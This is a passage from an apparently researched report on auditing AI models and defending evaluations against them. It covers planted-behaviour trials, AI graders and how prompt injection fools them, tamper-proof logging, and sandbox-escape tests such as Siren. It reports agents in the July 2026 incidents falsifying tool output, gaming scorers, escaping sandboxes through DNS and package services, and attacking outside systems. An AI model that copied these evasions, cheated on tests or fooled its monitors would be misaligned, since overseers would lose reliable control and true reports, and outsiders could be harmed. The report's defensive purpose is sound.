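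This is stronger evidence than a plausible description because it tests a prediction about the model's behaviour, but it can still be incomplete. In another experiment, the explanations suggested that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the researchers edited them to refer to a mouse. Steering succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. The plan may have been spread over several tokens or layers, while the intervention changed only one.

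Comparing independent methods can show which part of an explanation to trust. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator that returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its explanations referred to deception, so an auditor could have concluded that it had planned to mislead the user. But the references appeared only when the model wrote its answer. A separate method, which traces the influence of features, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied more on that result than on the calculator's. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned a deception.

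Methods that read the same activations can share an error, and hostile code that altered those activations could fool all of them. Evidence from outside the model, such as its training data, is more independent. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. An outside auditor can check this only if the developer shares the training data.

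Some findings, such as whether a model believes it is being tested, cannot be checked directly. The researchers instead changed conditions that should affect this belief, for instance by making test scenarios more realistic. Signs of test awareness in the explanations then changed as expected, even when the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. As a control, they ran the tool on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

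### Trials on models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test an audit by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the auditors find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind trial that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded.

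Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth had only remote access to the model and failed. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Automated agents using a tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found the cause of the same model's behaviour without the training data, which is better evidence that internal access can help.

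One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who know the answer can't repeat the trial. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models and used an AI agent to audit them. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

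The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making 896 runs per set. It finished each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
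| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read activations, but they need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat service may allow. The results therefore don't show that plain remote access is enough for an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate trial in which auditors with black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

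On average, tools that read or alter activations helped only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessions. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, agents using the tools did worse than agents using chat alone, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Some individual gains were large. Agents found one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, compared with eight when they had a sparse autoencoder. But the researchers had used this model while developing their tools, which may overstate the gain.

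The tools often produced useful evidence that the agents used poorly. When agents audited a model that faked coding solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test whether the model faked its solutions. Steering models towards honesty was harmful, because they often admitted to faults they didn't have and sent the agents after false leads. An auditor who gets a confession under steering should therefore check whether the model shows the confessed behaviour without steering.

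AuditBench probably overstates how well these tools would work against a determined supplier. The researchers added each behaviour through narrow extra training, which tends to leave traces that are easier to find than those of a more gradual change. They trained the models to resist questions, but not to evade tools that read activations. Since every model had something to find and a run could count as a success despite nine wrong guesses, the results also don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless model. An auditor running a similar trial should include some models with nothing planted in them, without telling the investigators which ones.

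Comparing the subject model with an earlier version can make hidden behaviours easier to find. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after extra training, and this helped an auditor find such behaviours. The approach suits a supplier's modified copy of a well-known open model, because the auditor can download the original from its developer.

### Reliance on internal evidence

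*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely. That goal has proved difficult, and the team now favours safety work likely to have an effect within 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

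Lindsey also gives a reason to keep developing interpretability tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so transcripts may reveal less about how newer models reach their answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

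The evidence supports using these tools to find problems much more than to clear a model. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". On AuditBench's hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. If one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the tools find it at this rate and never raise a false alarm, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the model has such a behaviour only from 10% to about 8%.

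## Protecting scores, transcripts and AI graders from the model's output

Since interpretability tools can seldom clear a model, most audits still depend on scores and transcripts, which the subject model helps to produce.

### How a result is produced

In an agentic test, the model acts, a tool returns output, software logs both, a scorer decides whether the run passed, and a person reads a summary. The summary may be a single percentage for hundreds of runs.

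| Step | What the subject model can influence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The action and the reasoning written with it | The stated reason is misleading |
| Tool output | The output, if the model controls the programs that produce it | The log accurately records false output |
| Log | Its contents, and the log itself if the model can reach it | The auditor reads an edited record |
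| Score | The answer, any code the scorer runs and any text an AI grader reads | A failed run passes |
| Summary | Any text that the summary repeats or relies on | The reader never learns of the problem |

If a program inside the sandbox writes the log, the model may be able to edit it. The auditor should treat such a log as the model's own account, and can use it to decide where to look but not to establish what happened. A log written outside the sandbox is evidence of what the model requested and what the sandbox returned, but it doesn't prove that the returned information was true.

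*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the log also include the grader's input, decision and rubric (the written marking rules). Otherwise nobody can check later whether a wrong score came from the answer or from the grading.

### Falsified output in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

The best public evidence about tampering comes from the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts and published their findings in August.

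Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents could produce correct answers without completing their tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject such answers, although OpenAI had not set up that check. Because of this expectation, they looked for ways to make the record seem legitimate.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool output that an agent had falsified. All the examples the investigators saw were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also changed some logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a different record, which the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing.

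OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is consistent with the investigators' findings if OpenAI means that no agent altered the stored logs, but not if it means that the graders would have seen only genuine output, because the false output was in the transcripts themselves.

The investigation has serious limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and OpenAI supplied all the data. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so the 7% figure doesn't measure how often OpenAI's agents falsify output in general. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 to 13 July, before agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

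The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in free API credits. The agents overlooked data, reported differences that didn't exist and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no specific lie.

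The AI search missed some falsified output that the investigators knew about, so the true share in these transcripts is probably higher than 7%. Skilful falsification would also be the hardest to find. The investigators think they would have seen some medium-severity cases if agents had managed anything large. This is reasonable, but it relies on the same AI readers that missed the known cases.

### Keeping scores and records out of reach

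Scoring a run is safest after it has ended. The auditor stops everything the model started, copies out only its answer or code, and scores the copy on a fresh machine that holds the original tests. If scoring happens in the old sandbox, a program the model left running could change the tests or the result. Submitted code is still untrusted on the new machine, so it should run without network access or credentials, and in a separate process from the program that decides the score.

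CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* similarly recommends stopping agents from editing any file used in scoring. It notes that SWE-bench Verified usually restores its tests before scoring an answer. It also suggests adding tests that the agent never sees. A program that only returns the expected values for the visible tests would fail these.

The answer key should be on a machine that the sandbox can't reach. OpenAI describes a training task where an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it and received a reward. Answers also need to be unpredictable, since the agents in the July incident worked theirs out without finding a stored key. If the task is to retrieve a secret string, the auditor can generate a new random one for each run. CAISI says version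 histories can also reveal solutions.

For the log, the auditor can use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones. The evaluation's main process should have permission to add entries and nothing more, in case an agent takes it over. A chain of hashes makes later changes visible:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*),

where *H* is the function that computes the hash. Each hash depends on the one before, so changing one entry changes every later hash. The auditor keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere else and compares it with the log at the end. This reveals edits, but it can't reveal output that was already false when it entered the log.

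To find false output, the auditor needs records that the model didn't help write. The network gateway records connections, and the host of the virtual machine can record which programs started and when. If the transcript shows a failed download while the gateway shows 40 megabytes arriving, the auditor knows that something is wrong. Security alerts, not transcripts, exposed the incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes another case, in which a faulty test was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt failed and set off an alert.

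Comparing records requires accurate times. The transcripts OpenAI supplied had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Many transcripts also lacked small parts of the run, often because a container had reset. The auditor should store each event with a timestamp outside the sandbox as it happens, instead of saving the whole transcript at the end.

### How an answer can manipulate an AI grader

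An AI grader receives the auditor's rubric and the subject model's answer as one sequence of text. Its developer has trained it to follow the rubric and assess the answer, but nothing in the network strictly separates the two, so the grader can end up following instructions contained in the answer, which is called prompt injection. This can happen without the subject model intending it, because a web page or file that it read during the test may contain an instruction that reaches the grader in the transcript.

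Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reviewed 45 studies of AI graders. The table gives results from three of them:

| Manipulation | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions placed in the answer or in the grader's own prompt | Three open-weight models | Average success of 50–68%, with a peak of 73.8% |
| The same | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Average success of 27–44% |
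| A few words added to a text | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and a smaller model | Success of up to about 70% |
| Answers with almost no content | GPT-4o, Claude 4 and others | False passes in up to 80% of cases |

The first two rows come from one study by Maloyan and Namiot. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same peak and nearly the same rates of attack transfer between open models, so it probably describes the same experiments and isn't independent confirmation.

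These averages probably overstate what a subject model could do. They appear to include attacks on the grader's own prompt, which the auditor controls, and those attacks succeeded 15 percentage points more often than attacks placed in the answer. Most of the graders are also old. Newer ones may resist attacks better, but an auditor should measure this.

A model can also mislead a grader without giving it instructions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this with 800 records of agents using websites. It rewrote only the agents' reasoning, leaving their actions and screenshots unchanged, then asked nine models that can read images whether each agent had completed its task.

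Reasoning that claimed progress the agent had not made misled the AI graders most. It led GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V to pass 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed runs. Changing only the style of the reasoning, for example by making it sound more confident, led to an increase of 5 to 10 points. A grader's accuracy on the original records did not predict how well it resisted these manipulations.

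The researchers also tried warning the graders not to trust the agent's reasoning. With the warning, false passes rose by 18 points instead of 27 for GPT-4o, and by 3 points instead of 7.5 for o4-mini. But graders that were harder to fool also tended to reject more runs that had succeeded, which is a serious drawback in a test for dangerous capabilities.

### Making a grader harder to fool

The most direct defence is to show the grader less untrusted text. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of AI judges that check a hacking agent's commands before they run, measures this exposure as the share of the judge's input that an attacker may control. Tool output and the agent's reasoning increase that share, but they also give the judge useful context. How much to show depends on what the grader is checking. A grader checking whether a file contains the correct result needs the file but not the model's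 reasoning, while one checking for cheating usually needs most of the transcript.

The auditor should put the rubric in the grader's instructions and the model's output in a separate, clearly marked block, and the instructions should say that everything in the block is material to assess. If the markers contain a random string, the model can't write a convincing end marker in its answer. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and others, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) also recommend clear boundaries because their graders sometimes carried on with the task in the transcript instead of marking it. They advise asking the grader to cite the passages it relied on, because graders sometimes report things that aren't there. Injection remains possible even with these measures, since the grader still reads the model's output.

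If an AI grader has no tools, a malicious answer can do little more than make it give a wrong mark. If the grader can run commands or send messages, an instruction hidden in an answer could make it act on the auditor's systems. But tools can also make grading more accurate. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, the AI grader treats the agent's final report as unverified claims. When the evidence is unclear, it writes programs to recalculate the results from the saved files. Its verdicts on 396 runs agreed with human graders' verdicts with an F1 score of 0.82. To limit the risk of giving a grader tools, an auditor can have it work on a copy of the files in a disposable sandbox with no network access. The saved files could still be false, and RECLAIM's grader doesn't check them by repeating the original experiments.

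Using several graders helps if most of them resist the attack. In Maloyan and Namiot's study, attacks got past single defences 32–67% of the time, while committees of seven different models cut the success rate to as low as 10–19%. If an attack fools each of seven graders independently 30% of the time, it fools the majority about 13% of the time. If it fools each one 60% of the time, it fools the majority 71% of the time, which is worse than using a single grader. Real graders are not independent, because attacks on one open model worked on another 50–63% of the time. The auditor should choose strong graders from different developers and send disagreements to a person.

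The subject model shouldn't grade itself. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that models can recognise and prefer their own writing, and that a reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. A grader or rubric from the supplier is also a poor choice. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which tampering with 1% of a grader's training data tripled the scores of the attacker's model. In another study, small changes to a rubric made a grader much less accurate at judging harmful answers, though it still did well on the usual validation tests. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals.

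Fixed rules can catch some grader errors. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found that its main grader sometimes gave points for empty answers or for runs that did no real work. Rules now flag such cases and send them to a second grader from a different model family, which can reduce the score to zero. This procedure can only lower scores, so it doesn't correct runs that were wrongly failed.

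Finally, the auditor should mix the real transcripts with seeded ones whose correct verdicts are known, including honest passes, known cheats and harmless attempts at prompt injection. The seeded transcripts show how often the grader makes mistakes in this audit. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the grading model changes.

### Reviewing transcripts for cheating

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on cheating from CAISI, which is part of NIST. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. Two forms are solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the scoring.

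The reported share of logs in which cheating led to a pass was 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models crashed servers instead of using the specified flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, contamination accounted for 0.1% and grader gaming for 0.2%. These figures are lower bounds, and they are shares of all logs, so the share of passes that were false would be higher.

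CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the centre found these cases. Three AI reviewers read each transcript, along with its score, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and listed the numbers of the relevant messages. The system reported a case if the average confidence was at least 5, and CAISI staff then checked each successful case.

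CAISI began with AI reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases the reviewers miss. Telling the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. The auditor therefore has to keep solutions where the reviewers can read them but the model being audited can't.

Clearer rules for models also reduced false alarms in the transcript review. For example, CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt prohibited looking up further details about a flaw, although a human researcher would reasonably download the affected program's source code. The new prompt allows this but forbids looking up detailed analyses or attack code. CAISI advises evaluators to enforce the rules as well, by discarding rare violations by hand or making common ones fail automatically. Its 2025 policy of letting agents install packages during cybersecurity tests needs more caution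 now, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service.

An auditor should record an attempt to cheat separately from its effect on the score. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, does this with 13 checks, including one for invented test results. It flags a blocked attempt but leaves the score unchanged unless the behaviour changed the verdict. Keeping the checks up to date takes about one working day per batch of runs.

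Transcript review can also reveal that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents. After they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

One objection to AI reviewers is that somebody then has to check them, which brings back the original problem. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. This argument is convincing for ordinary errors, but less so if the subject model wrote the transcript to mislead its reader. People therefore still need to read some transcripts.

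### How many passes a person should read

Suppose that 2% of an audit's passes are false and a reviewer reads *n* passes chosen at random. Each one is genuine with probability 0.98, so the chance of seeing at least one false pass is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

so the reviewer has to read 149 passes. The number rises quickly as false passes become rarer:

| Share of passes that are false | Passes to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
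|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

If the audit has only 400 passes, eight of them false, reading 124 is enough, because each genuine pass the reviewer reads raises the share of false ones among the rest. A reviewer who overlooks one false pass in five, however, would need to read 186 passes from a large audit instead of 149. Finding no false passes among 149 suggests that the false-pass rate is below 2%, but doesn't show that it is zero.

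AI reviewers can help people choose which passes to read. Suppose an audit has 2,000 passes, 40 of them false, and the AI reviewers catch 80% of the false passes and wrongly flag 2% of the genuine ones. They flag about 71 passes, including 32 of the false ones, and a person can read all 71. The other eight false passes are among about 1,930 unflagged ones, and a person would have to read about 600 of these for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling unflagged transcripts. They also recommend keeping human raters unaware of the AI's verdicts.

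The auditor can also estimate the number of false passes from the AI reviewers' error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should use a grader's measured miss rate to correct the result, and not just report it alongside. It uses the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a method from 1978. If *q* is the share of passes that the AI reviewers flag, *d* the share of false passes they catch and *f* the share of genuine passes they wrongly flag, then

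share of passes that are false = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the example, *q* is about 3.55%, so the estimate is (0.0355 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2%. The auditor can measure *d* and *f* with seeded cases. If the subject model's cheating is subtler than the cheating in the seeded cases, *d* will be too high and the estimate too low.

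## What outside evaluators are asked to do, and how to check it

An auditor can skip most of the safeguards described so far without its client noticing. On 31 August 2026, after Claude models under test had broken into real organisations' systems, Anthropic published practices that it had asked its outside testers to adopt. They are specific enough for a third party to check, so they are also a good basis for judging other audits.

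### Whom Anthropic's practices cover

The practices cover every organisation that tests unreleased Anthropic models that have reduced cyber safeguards. They apply in full when a tester runs cybersecurity evaluations with its own software, sandboxes or agents. Customers who use released models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, don't have to follow them. Anthropic says it follows the practices in its own tests. In August it was preparing similar practices for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

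Anthropic gives two reasons for singling out these testers. First, its released models have classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block, for example, malware development, whereas testers work with weaker filters. Second, cybersecurity tests favour persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear. The second reason also applies to other agentic tests. For example, the agent that first left a file in OpenAI's package service was working on a spreadsheet. An auditor would therefore do well to follow the practices whenever the model can run commands.

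### What testers have to do, and why

By default, the sandbox should have no internet access except a connection to the model's API. The tester should verify this from inside the sandbox before every evaluation, because two organisations can each assume that the other has closed a connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection in the July incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

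That test should include lookups through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses, because an agent can use them to communicate outside a sandbox that blocks web traffic. Green (2026) mentions in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent had reached a remote chatbot through DNS.

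API keys should stay outside the sandbox, where a separate program can attach them to the model's requests. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's engineers, who explain that credentials that were never in the sandbox can't be stolen from it, whether by a user, an attacker or a model taking a shortcut.

Before the real runs, the tester should have the subject model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first reads the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If a model has a 0.5% chance of escaping in any one run, 20 trial runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but the chance of at least one escape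 in 1,000 real runs is about 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

This check relies on the subject model's effort and honesty, so a model that gives up early or hides what it found makes the sandbox look stronger than it is. The tester can reduce this risk by giving the same task to a capable model from another developer.

The tester should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents given impossible or broken tasks are more likely to look for solutions outside the intended scope. Anthropic asks only that a task be solvable in principle. Running a reference solution in the sandbox is a better check, because it also reveals missing tools or permissions.

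Every prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants these phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false, and a model that believes it may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise.

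A model may also ignore an instruction. Country News reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took two unapproved actions in UK AISI's test, and both used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited. UK AISI wrote in its own report that the agent had no specific instruction against using the open internet, but this may refer only to the runs with Mythos 5. If OpenAI is right, prompt instructions can supplement a closed network but not replace it.

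Finally, a monitor should follow the model's written reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. The monitor needs a description of the scope, and it should alert a person and end the exercise if the run goes beyond that scope. Before the incidents, Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its new internal monitor blocks suspicious commands before they run. The practices for partners don't require this, so a partner's monitor could comply and still react only after the first harmful action.

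When a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope.

### What other evaluators have announced

UK AISI had announced its own changes on 4 August. They overlap with Anthropic's practices on networks, monitoring and solvable tasks:

| Subject | Anthropic's practices for partners | UK AISI's incident report |
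|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default, with exceptions agreed case by case | Detailed controls in its simulated networks; staff must justify access |
| Keys | Outside the sandbox | Not mentioned |
| Escape test before the runs | Required, under supervision | Not mentioned |
| Solvable tasks | Confirm before the runs | Extra checks that the intended route works |
| Scope in the prompt | Stated as instructions | No rule on wording |
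| Live monitoring | Alerts a person and ends the run | Able to flag or block actions |

UK AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. An auditor can avoid the same mistake by setting an expiry date for each such decision or reviewing it whenever a more capable model arrives. The report gave no date for the new monitoring and no measure of how well it works. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

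Anthropic asks testers to verify the configuration but doesn't require software that blocks a run when the check fails, as the strict level of METR's Hawk platform does. Automatic blocking is more dependable than having a person repeat the check over many runs.

The website Noqta reports that Irregular, whose environments were involved in the July incidents, paused its evaluations, notified those affected and corrected the configuration. A client should still ask how Irregular now isolates its environments and who tests that isolation. Noqta also reports that OpenAI will review network access, isolation, credentials, stop conditions and escalation for high-risk third-party tests. OpenAI has promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

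Anthropic's August post leaves compliance largely to trust. It doesn't name the partners that have committed to the practices, and it sets out no inspections, required evidence or penalties.

### Siren and the effect of clear rules

Instructions in a prompt take almost no effort to add, so it is useful to know how well they work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the agent finish.

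There are 26 such sandboxes, built with containers, gVisor, virtual machines and other methods. The bait may be a credential, a file or a simulated internet service. Some prompts add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, but none gives the agent permission to leave. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the combinations produce more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test. A second, sealed sandbox surrounds each weakened one to protect real systems.

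According to 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Anthropic separately counts reaching or trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation. Anthropic calls the last misaligned use.

Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside their sandboxes in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6–1.6%. Misaligned use was more common in Mythos 5.1 (12.7%) and Mythos 5 (25.8%). For containment, the relevant figure is how often a model reaches outside at all, because an agent that only looks around outside its sandbox may already have read another client's files.

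Anthropic then changed the prompts and tools:

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about failure | Changed by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that gives the agent broad authority over its machine, or tells it to search thoroughly and report what it checked | Fell by 23–26 points in five of six models |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Fell by 7–33 points |
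| Describe the sandbox and list six rules | Fell by 68–96% of the original rate |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and "auto mode", which checks actions before they run | Fell to 0–3.7% of scenarios |

One of the six rules required the agent to stop and say so if the task needed something it didn't have. With the rules in place, the four newer models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, down from 21% or more. Their rates fell by roughly 90% or more, so the smallest reduction, 68%, must belong to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. Clear rules therefore helped least with a model that was more inclined to misuse what it found. With all three measures combined, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

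The effect of the search instructions is awkward for auditors, who often tell a model to search thoroughly so that they don't underestimate the model. A prompt can still ask for a thorough search while limiting it to named folders or addresses.

Even at the best of these rates, 2%, an auditor who ran 1,000 tests in a sandbox with this kind of weakness would expect about 20 runs to reach outside it. Anthropic says that the measures don't replace a correctly configured and patched sandbox, and that the results don't measure how often agents escape in ordinary use. Siren's tasks are also routine software work, and the rules might have less effect in a hacking test, where the prompt asks for an attack.

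A developer's tests of its own models have further limits. Anthropic trained the models, wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as misaligned use. O'Rahilly told Wired (reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving*, 2026) that Anthropic had added this kind of behaviour to its training data and to a few reinforcement learning environments, which may explain much of the improvement. If the training scenarios resembled those in Siren, the models' scores on Siren could improve more than their behaviour in other situations. An outside group could test this by writing new scenarios and keeping them from Anthropic.

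The models may also recognise the test. O'Rahilly says other experiments suggest that Claude behaves more responsibly when it believes a scenario is real, which would mean Siren's results overstate how badly it behaves in real use. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The evidence that clear rules help is still fairly strong, because Anthropic compared the same models in the same scenarios with and without the rules. The drop in misaligned use between generations of models is weaker evidence, because the models' training, abilities and awareness of tests all changed too.

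### Does isolation hide what a model can do?

UK AISI allowed internet access because strict isolation could defeat the purpose of a test. A model that fails in a sealed sandbox might succeed outside it, and a government that relied on the sandbox result would be unprepared. The institute also discovered the attempts to deceive a software maintainer only because it had allowed internet access.

A test with internet access can still give inaccurate results. Some agents in the institute's test reused material that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. A model might also pass by finding a published solution.

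Preinstalled tools and saved web pages can provide much of the realism without the live internet. When Anthropic studied its models' behaviour after the incidents, it used another language model to produce the result of every command, so no action reached a real system. Such a simulation can include people for the agent to deceive, but the agent may notice that something is artificial.

When a live monitor stops a run, that run has no result. Suppose a model solves 60 of 200 tasks and the monitor stops its runs on another 30. Without the monitor, the success rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 45%, so the auditor should report the stopped runs separately instead of counting them as failures.

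These replies answer most of the objection, but some attacks depend on real people and services behaving unpredictably, which no saved copy can reproduce. The auditor should then state that the result holds only for the sealed environment and may understate the model's ability. The alternative is to test on people who haven't agreed to take part, and UK AISI's experience shows that a single careful maintainer may be all that prevents harm.

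### Who audits the auditors

Anthropic sets the rules for testing its own models and has a stake in the results. It has good reason to demand better containment, since its models harmed outsiders. But deciding jointly whether a test may use the internet also gives the developer some influence over which tests take place. An evaluator can disclose this influence by listing in its report any test that the developer refused or restricted.

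Independent reviews are another check, and METR has become the usual reviewer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that by the end of August, OpenAI had published METR's review of its incident, while Anthropic was still planning a review. UK AISI also said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. Preparing for a review can help too, as Anthropic found its fourth incident while doing so.

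Relying on one reviewer is risky because a blind spot in METR's methods could affect the accounts of several organisations at once. METR also evaluates models itself and depends on developers for access, so somebody else should review METR. Outsiders can use METR's public documentation to see how Hawk is meant to work, but they would need records from particular runs to know that staff used it that way.

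Contractors deserve similar attention. ITPro reports that Irregular was the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One thorough inspection of a shared contractor could protect several developers. Without it, each developer may assume that another has already checked.

People outside the industry have also found problems. Green points to researchers who keep finding more traces of agent activity on public websites. Researchers can collect this kind of evidence without the cooperation of the organisation that ran the agents, but it covers only what the agents left in public.

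The six American companies that agreed to hire outside auditors must do so by 31 December, Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist. As reported, both deadlines concern the companies' safety arrangements, and neither sets security requirements for the auditors' own machines. A company could write such requirements into its auditor's contract now.

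### Responding to a suspected compromise

The incidents of 2026 suggest doing the tasks in the following order. The auditor should assign each one to a named person in advance, since an alert may come at night or on a weekend.

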